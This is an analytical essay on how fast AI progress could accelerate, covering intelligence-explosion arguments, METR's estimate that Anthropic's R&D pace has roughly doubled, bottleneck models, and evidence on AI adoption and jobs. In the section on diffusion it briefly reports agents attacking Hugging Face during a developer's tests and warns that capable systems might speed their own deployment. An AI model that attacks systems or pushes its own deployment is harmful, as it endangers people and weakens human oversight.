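In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one than people could, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

His argument leaves open how fast this would happen, or whether improvements would become so hard to find that the process would stop. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement produces about 1,700 in all before the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely. A tiny gain in research ability could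 therefore be enough to keep the process from dying out.

However, crossing that threshold would not necessarily cause a jump. With an average of 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,150 rounds to double. That is almost a century if each round lasts a month, or about seven weeks if each lasts an hour. A forecast therefore depends on how far above one the average is and how long each round takes.

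### The case for continuity

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case against a sudden takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that greatly speeds up research, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that speeds it up a little less. Many companies are competing to make useful systems, so they have good reason to build and use the worse version first. By the time the better one arrives, research is already moving faster, and the new system speeds it up only a little more.

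Christiano's "slow" takeoff was still extremely fast. In his definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first, but not that their effects would grow in proportion to their ability. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet only humans have built a civilisation. Christiano replied that natural selection did not select for the ability to produce technology, so it left easy gains untouched, whereas companies look for every profitable gain. In their 2021 debates, Yudkowsky added that regulation and slow adoption could keep early AI systems from changing the economy much, so world output might give no warning of a jump.

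The Atlantic speed record partly supports both men, because gradual gains in aircraft range led to a sudden jump in the record. The AI equivalent of aircraft range is how much the systems speed up research, which is worth tracking because their effect on the economy may appear much later.

### How steady automation can bring a late surge

A simple formula, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, shows how the slowest part of research limits the whole:

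speed-up = 1/((1 - s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of research time spent on work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster AI makes that work. The rest takes as long as before.

| Share sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

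If AI takes on another tenth of research work each year and does it ten times faster, research is only 1.8 times as fast after five years. It is 5.3 times as fast after nine years and 10 times as fast after ten. If AI does the work a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up rises from 9.2 times to 100 times in the tenth year. Steady automation can therefore produce most of the acceleration at the end. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, which would delay or prevent the surge.

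The formula also explains why large gains in programming can have a modest overall effect. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay published before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. If engineering took up half of all research time, research overall would be only 1.2 times as fast.

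Some of the remaining time goes to experiments, because researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a new method works. Training occupies chips for hours or weeks, no matter how quickly AI wrote the code. If experiments take up 30% of the time and cannot be sped up, research as a whole can become at most about 3.3 times as fast. AI could raise this limit by catching mistakes before an expensive run or by learning more from small experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

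### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees.

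METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using additional evidence it could not publish, METR more broadly judges that the pace of progress has about doubled, though it also considers 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace plausible. This broader judgement applies only to well-specified tasks.

The result seems to have surprised METR. In uncutnews.ch's German version of the summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says a marked acceleration should be unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends on growing computation. Most of the METR staff on the project now think one has happened, though they still disagree among themselves.

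METR was confident that training computation had not begun to grow faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the loop.) This is a reasonable argument against a single cause, but a series of ordinary breakthroughs could also keep the pace up for a year.

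According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI raised it from there to 1.9 times, making the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

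So far AI mostly assists researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though the researchers METR interviewed described "signs of life". This is closer to the gradual build-up Christiano expected than to Good's machine, but it has been quick.

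### Why staff estimates count for little

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model who answered informal Slack polls thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

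Under the bottleneck formula, a twelvefold personal gain on 40% of the work that sets the company's pace would make the company about 1.6 times as fast overall, which matches METR's estimate of AI's contribution. The polls are therefore compatible with the estimate, but they add little support for it, because a much smaller personal gain on a slightly larger share of the work would give the same result.

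In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a further problem. People may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and so get through far more work without making much more progress.

The same difficulty affects figures for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) put the eightfold increase into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had at least doubled each researcher's effective output. But he assumed that the code was as good, line for line, as before and no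 wordier, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### What could make the estimate wrong

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as a way to avoid giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

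The benchmark estimate also depends on which models are included and how their scores are analysed. According to Bot Mutiny, different analyses gave accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores more reliable.

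METR thought Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the gap between such benchmarks and real research at OpenAI and Google is a reason to take that bias seriously. However, METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and an average over the year would understate that rise. The acceleration is still plausible, but "about twice as fast" describes only one company's progress on one kind of task.

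### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

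KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

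McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. On 10 November, the company stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the filing is partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

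Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures come from ratings by Claude models, and people still supervised the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation reaches the steepest part of the bottleneck table, where the result depends on the few tasks that remain, and six months of data on easier tasks provide little evidence about those.

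### Progress the public cannot see

METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released. They finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at the released models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Adding newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

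Because companies hold back models, the public can see a jump even when progress inside the company is smooth. Anthropic's index rose faster after Opus 4.5, at roughly 29 points a year. At that pace, a model held back for six months would be about 14 points behind the company's best when it came out. If Anthropic then released its best model without delay, the public would see a sudden gain equal to almost a year of progress at the pace before Opus 4.5.

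*Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. A near-term forecast based on public models can therefore be out of date when it is made. The gap between internal and public models matters less for long-run forecasts, unless it keeps growing.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI can double the pace of research without starting an explosion. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, the extra research only offsets the difficulty, and the pace levels off or falls. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. He starts from an equation that economists use for technological progress:

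dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1-β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, and δ is a constant. When λ is below 1, doubling R less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

AI progress increases research output in two ways. It raises the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, which Tadepalli calls capability, and it raises efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computation on those tasks. A 1% rise in A reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% and increases efficiency by η%. An explosion then requires both

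λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 - σ)β) > 1

σ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. If efficiency rises but capability does not, a company can run a huge number of AI programmers, but people still have to do the remaining tasks, which holds up the work. If only capability rises, AI can do almost everything, but the same chips have to cover far more tasks, so they can't run enough copies to get much done.

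The simple bottleneck formula corresponds to σ = 0, where nothing can substitute for the work that isn't automated. With half the tasks automated, research speed can at most double. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which raises that limit to almost six times. With 90% automated, the limit is 10 times under the simple formula and more than 350 times under Tadepalli's. These limits assume unlimited AI labour, so actual speed-ups would be lower, but they suggest that a large acceleration may not require full automation.

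Tadepalli estimated the two conditions by combining METR's time horizons with published estimates of efficiency gains. An explosion requires both values to be above 1. The value for capability was 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the value for efficiency was 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he ran the model with inputs drawn from their ranges of uncertainty, an explosion occurred in 49% of runs.

This result depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ tenfold.

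Even when the conditions hold, the word "explosion" can mislead, because growth may accelerate slowly. In the long run, a value of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, raises the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5%. At 2.52, the top of the interval for efficiency, each doubling would nearly triple the growth rate. A forecaster who knows only that the loop is self-sustaining can't tell whether to expect a jump or a slow acceleration over many years.

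Tadepalli leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments. If computation is a serious bottleneck, 49% is too high. He also assumes that each percentage gain in technology has the same effect at every level, but the last research tasks may differ from the earlier ones. On the other hand, real companies keep buying chips, so their progress could speed up for some years even if the loop could not sustain itself.

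In a September 2026 paper, Tom Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback too weak to sustain itself. Tadepalli explains that Cunningham's team also distinguishes capability from efficiency, but focuses on measuring how progress responds to research overall. Tadepalli derives that response from a model of separate tasks, which requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. The two conclusions are closer than they sound, because Tadepalli's central value for efficiency is only 7% above the threshold. Neither supports a confident forecast in either direction.

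AI researchers also disagree about what happens once AI can do most of their work. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration METR measured. METR's finding strengthens the case that AI can become a capable assistant without a further breakthrough. It does not settle whether autonomous research needs one, because AI at Anthropic has not yet done the most important work alone.

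### Telling a lasting loop from a temporary boost

A temporary boost and a self-sustaining loop both begin with faster progress, so METR's result fits either. If AI has sped up research once and does not speed it up further, Anthropic's index should keep rising at about its present rate, or more slowly as ideas get harder to find. In a self-sustaining loop, the rate would keep increasing from one generation of models to the next, even after allowing for additional chips and staff.

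Benchmark scores alone may not show the difference soon. If the rate rose from 1.9 to 2.5 times the old one, it would still be within METR's current confidence interval. Withholding the newest model from capability research would be a more direct test, since progress should slow if that model was driving it. Anthropic's new 14-day rule does this, but the company's index rises by only about one point in two weeks, so any change would be too small to detect.

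A better measure is how much less computation each new generation of models needs to reach the same score, because Tadepalli's result depends most on this saving. If the saving grows faster each year while staff and computation for experiments grow no faster than before, AI is probably speeding up its own development. METR saw Anthropic's historical efficiency data, but the estimates of algorithmic progress are among the material the company redacted.

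## How does progress in capability turn into effects on society?

Faster research at an AI company has little effect outside it until people use the new models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

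### From a model to a changed industry

A developer whose model can assess insurance claims may hold it back for legal or strategic reasons. Once the model is on sale, someone has to build a product around it that can read an insurer's records and pass doubtful cases to a person. An insurer then has to decide whether the product is worth its price and the cost of its mistakes. If the insurer buys it but keeps the same teams and approval rules, claims that AI assesses in seconds will still wait days for a manager's signature. Customers notice a change only when the insurer reorganises the work and pays out sooner or charges less, and job seekers notice when it hires different people.

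Some of these steps are much faster than others. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Trying a chatbot takes a few minutes and requires no one's permission, whereas changing who may approve a claim can involve regulators, contracts and retraining. So rapid user growth is poor evidence that wider effects are close.

### How a small gain can change a whole class of tasks

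Steady progress can still have sudden effects, because a firm's decision to adopt AI depends on whether it saves money. Suppose a person does a task for $40. An AI attempt costs $2, checking it costs $30, and the person redoes every failure. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the average cost in dollars is

cost = 2 + 30 + 40(1 - p)

This is below $40 only if p is above 80%. If checking costs $8 instead, AI pays above 25%.

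| Success rate | Average cost with $30 checking | Average cost with $8 checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $64.00 | $42.00 |
| 30% | $60.00 | $38.00 |
| 50% | $52.00 | $30.00 |
| 78% | $40.80 | $18.80 |
| 82% | $39.20 | $17.20 |
| 95% | $34.00 | $12.00 |

When checking is expensive, raising AI's success rate from 20% to 78% changes nothing, but raising it to 82% makes AI the cheaper choice for every task with these costs. The saving is only 80 cents a task, though, and $37.20 of the remaining $39.20 still pays for human work. That work suddenly becomes mostly checking. A firm that needed to save $5 a task to cover the cost of switching would wait until the success rate reached 92.5%.

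Cheaper checking can have a much larger effect than a better model. With the model's success rate fixed at 78%, cutting the cost of checking from $30 to $8 lowers the firm's cost from the $40 it would pay a person to $18.80.

The firm reaches another threshold when it can stop checking. If an undetected failure costs $1,000 in all, skipping the check becomes cheaper just below 97% success. The average cost per task is $32 at 97% and $12 at 99%. Going from 97% to 99% therefore saves $20 a task, while going from 80% to 97% saves only $8.

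Tasks differ in how much effort they take to do and to check, so AI becomes worth using for them at different levels of capability. If those levels are spread out, steady gains in capability produce fairly steady adoption, just as many separate jumps in skill can add up to a smooth average. Sudden effects are more likely where thousands of people do similar work, or where one new tool makes all their work easier to check.

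### More code, but not much more software

Conversely, a jump in capability can have little visible effect. The best evidence comes from software, where AI tools are furthest along.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before adding them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

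The announcement itself made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing, reaching roughly double its original level after nine months. Some of that rise came from company-wide changes. The team's main estimate, which adjusts for those changes, was that AI had raised output by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, with wide uncertainty, though the team argues that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

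Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both came out during the study, and METR's time horizon more than doubled between them. But the company's output alone would not have shown when the models improved. When the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The new models may still have made a difference, because developers adopted them over several months while also using AI more.

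The extra code also had to go through review. The company's number of pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. In terms of the invented example, the company reduced the work of checking each change partly by having people check a smaller share of them. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but it doesn't show whether the code is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

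This company was close to a best case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. The gain was 44% in repositories started in 2022 or later, but about 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful the changes were.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring finished products. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines changed by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases (finished versions made available to users) by only 20%. With all types of AI tool combined, coding activity rose by up to 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The figure for releases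 excludes agents that work unattended, because they can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, coding activity rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, the same kind of bottleneck that limits the automation of AI research. On a scale where 0 means AI's output cannot replace any human effort at the next stage, they estimated a value of 0.25, while Tadepalli assumed 0.61 for AI research. If the lower value also held for research, automating half of the tasks could speed it up at most 2.5 times, instead of almost six. The 0.25 estimate is only suggestive because it comes from a simple model fitted to early autocomplete tools. Newer tools also help with later stages, and the researchers expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as AI does more of that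 work.

Even the extra releases have not attracted many users. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total downloads of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Google's store or the Chrome Web Store. On Apple's store, where the team could not see downloads, the number of ratings did not rise either. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. With that change, the number of new apps has to grow by half to keep the number with at least ten ratings from falling.

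The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to discover and use them. The data fit both explanations and cover barely a year of the newer tools. They also leave out software that firms write for their own use, where some of the benefit may be.

### What firms report

Published figures for AI adoption range from under a fifth of firms to almost nine in ten, largely because surveys use different questions and sample different firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the results of a regular survey of whether firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only use "in producing goods or services", but it now covers any business function.

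On the old question, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that firms using AI accounted for 11% of employment, a recent fall of one percentage point. On the new question, the bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) put the share at 32% for November 2025 to January 2026. Adoption is very unlikely to have almost tripled in a few weeks, so the change of wording probably explains most of the difference.

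AI use is much higher in other surveys. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない?* (2026) describes a survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had completed its training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

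| Survey | What it counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17% to 20% of firms |
| Census Bureau, firms with at least 250 employees | The same | 37% of firms |
| NBER, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any AI technology | 69% of firms |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Any use of AI | 86% of firms |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | AI fully integrated into core operations | 15% of firms |

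In the NBER survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The average effect on sales per employee was a 0.29% gain. Those answers predate most of the models released in 2026, and executives may not notice small gains. The respondents themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it.

The owners in the Goldman Sachs survey were more positive. Of those who used AI, 93% reported a positive impact on their business, and 74% named greater efficiency and time savings as a major benefit. Those answers do not show how large the gains were, and the sample does not represent small firms in general. But the survey shows a wide gap, within one group of businesses, between using AI and reorganising around it.

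Adoption also varies widely by industry. In early May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

Firms' own plans have been a useful near-term forecast of how many will use AI, though they don't predict how much firms will gain from it. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June was in line with this. For the first half of 2026, just over 20% expected to use it, and by 3 May, 19.8% of firms nationally were doing so.

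### Effects without further progress

Leicht's argument that adoption could continue through a plateau fits this evidence, since most American firms had reported no recent use of AI. Falling prices would lead some of them to start using it. In the invented example, cutting the price of an AI attempt would matter little, because an attempt already costs only $2. But if an attempt cost $30 and checking it cost $8, AI would need to succeed 95% of the time to be worth using. Cutting the price of an attempt to $3 would lower that threshold to 27.5%.

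Better ways of checking would help too. If the cost of checking fell from $30 to $18 in the original example, AI would become worth using at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. METR's 50% time horizons are roughly five times as long as its 80% horizons, so if costs rise in proportion to task length, the same model could take on tasks about five times as long. If time horizons double every seven months, it would take about 16 months to get the same gain from better models.

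People may also not have discovered everything existing models can do. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a research topic or a whole field and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Some of this work came from a model that had been publicly available for almost two months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but how much of the output is correct or new won't be known until someone does a full review, which they estimated would take them months.

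During a plateau, growth in effects would also depend on why people get more out of AI over time. If they are learning to use it better, their gains can continue without better models. In the study of 802 developers, output rose with each person's accumulated use, which suggests learning, but the researchers could not separate the effect of learning from that of improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the growing gains from coding agents came mainly from better models. The case for further growth in effects is therefore stronger for firms that have yet to adopt AI or reorganise around it than for people who already use it heavily.

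### Fast capability and slow diffusion

Capability and diffusion can each be fast or slow, which gives four combinations.

| | Fast diffusion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capability** | Effects follow new models within months, leaving little time to adjust | Ordinary life changes little while unused capability builds up |
| **Slow capability** | Existing uses spread quickly, and then their effects level off | Effects arrive gradually, and most people can see them coming |

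American firms as a whole are currently closest to the case where capability grows fast and diffusion is slow, although software developers have adopted AI much faster than most. In this case, outsiders who judge AI by the changes they see around them get the least warning. Suppose firms take two years to put a new model's abilities to use. If time horizons double every two years, the visible effects come from models one doubling behind the best. If time horizons double every four months, the effects come from models six doublings behind, and the best models can handle tasks 64 times as long. Firms could then put years of progress to use within a short time if they found an easier way to check AI's work or a product that was easier to adopt.

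Slow diffusion gives extra time to anyone who follows tests of AI capability. A government that sees AI begin to pass tests of accounting work, for example, may have years to prepare before accountants' jobs change. That advantage shrinks when companies keep their best models private, because public test results are then out of date.

AI can cause some harms without being widely adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a developer's own tests. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base safety and security measures on what AI can do, while policies on work and education can respond to economic effects as they appear. They also warn that very capable systems might help speed up their own deployment, which would leave less time to respond than past delays suggest.

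## What do near-term forecasts say about work and the economy?

Forecasts about jobs can fail in more ways than forecasts about AI capability, because they also depend on every step between a new model and a firm's decision to hire. Even so, some of the boldest near-term claims about AI are about jobs. Several have deadlines between 2026 and 2030, and employment data since ChatGPT's release already allow a partial check.

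### The forecasts

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. After five years, that would raise productivity by less than 0.35%.

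The job losses in Amodei's warning seem too small to produce the unemployment he forecasts. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records in which workers aged 22 to 25 held less than 10% of the jobs. About 57% of those workers were in the occupations most exposed to AI. If half of the young workers' jobs in those occupations disappeared, total employment would fall by less than 3%. Even if nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from, say, 4% to about 7%. Reaching 10% would take losses twice as large, so the forecast must also assume job losses among older workers, or further losses as unemployed people spend less.

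AI 2027, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives more specific dates. In the scenario, by late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year. By July 2027 companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers, while consultants who help firms adopt AI are in great demand. These economic details depend on the scenario's projections of what AI will be able to do.

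*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers, probably mostly chief executives or board members, at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more so for entry-level staff than for experienced workers. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire more experienced workers to supervise AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too. The survey answers don't show how many jobs would be affected.

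Hiring plans can also change quickly. According to figures collected in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), American employers surveyed in the autumn planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026 than from the previous class. By spring they planned to hire 5.6% more. A forecast based on the autumn survey would have been wrong about the direction of change within months.

### From professional tasks to jobs

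Forecasts of large job losses usually start from what AI can do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that comes closest to paid work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into its 1,320 tasks. The tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States, and the work produced includes spreadsheets, slide decks and design files.

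For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the 2025 comparison, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's own models had been improving at a roughly steady rate, so current models probably score higher. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that one is better.

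GDPval leaves out much of what a job involves, so a 47.6% score doesn't mean that AI can do 47.6% of anyone's job. Each task comes with full instructions and allows a single attempt, with no coworkers to consult and no company software to learn. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

Even a much higher score would not be enough to predict the effect on employment. The tasks took experts about seven hours on average, and each comparison took a grader a little over an hour. Suppose an expert lets the model try first, spends an hour checking the result, and redoes the 52.4% of tasks on which the model did worse than a person. The average task then takes 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, so each expert gets through about 1.5 times as much work. Whether a firm then needs fewer experts depends on how much more work its customers want at a lower price.

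If the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, and labour is its only cost, the number of workers it needs changes by a factor of

g^(ε - 1)

Here g is the factor by which output per worker rises, and ε measures how strongly sales respond to price. With g = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the firm needs 18% fewer workers. With ε = 1 it needs the same number, and with ε = 2 it needs 50% more. The same capability can therefore shrink an occupation or expand it, and a forecast that infers job losses directly from test scores implicitly assumes that ε is below 1. That assumption may hold for some kinds of software, since downloads of new apps have not risen with the number of apps, but it needs separate evidence in each industry.

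Revenue and usage figures also don't measure AI's effect on jobs. A company's sales are evidence that customers find its models worth paying for, but a firm may buy AI to replace an employee, help one, or do work that nobody did before.

The kind of task also matters. Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Managers who read that the work needed judgement and knowledge of the context were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee than those who read that it was standardised. The scenario was hypothetical, but the result suggests that junior jobs are at risk because of the tasks they contain, and that firms could keep those jobs by changing the tasks.

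### The gap for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI has begun to affect employment comes from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could speed up or take over the tasks in each occupation.

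Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, it grew by about 10%. Exposed employment is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace:

1 - 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere, so young workers fell behind because firms hired fewer of them. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs.

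The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment among the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall similarly where they mostly work with the model. This is the strongest sign in the data that AI contributed to the decline, because a general downturn in office work would not obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently.

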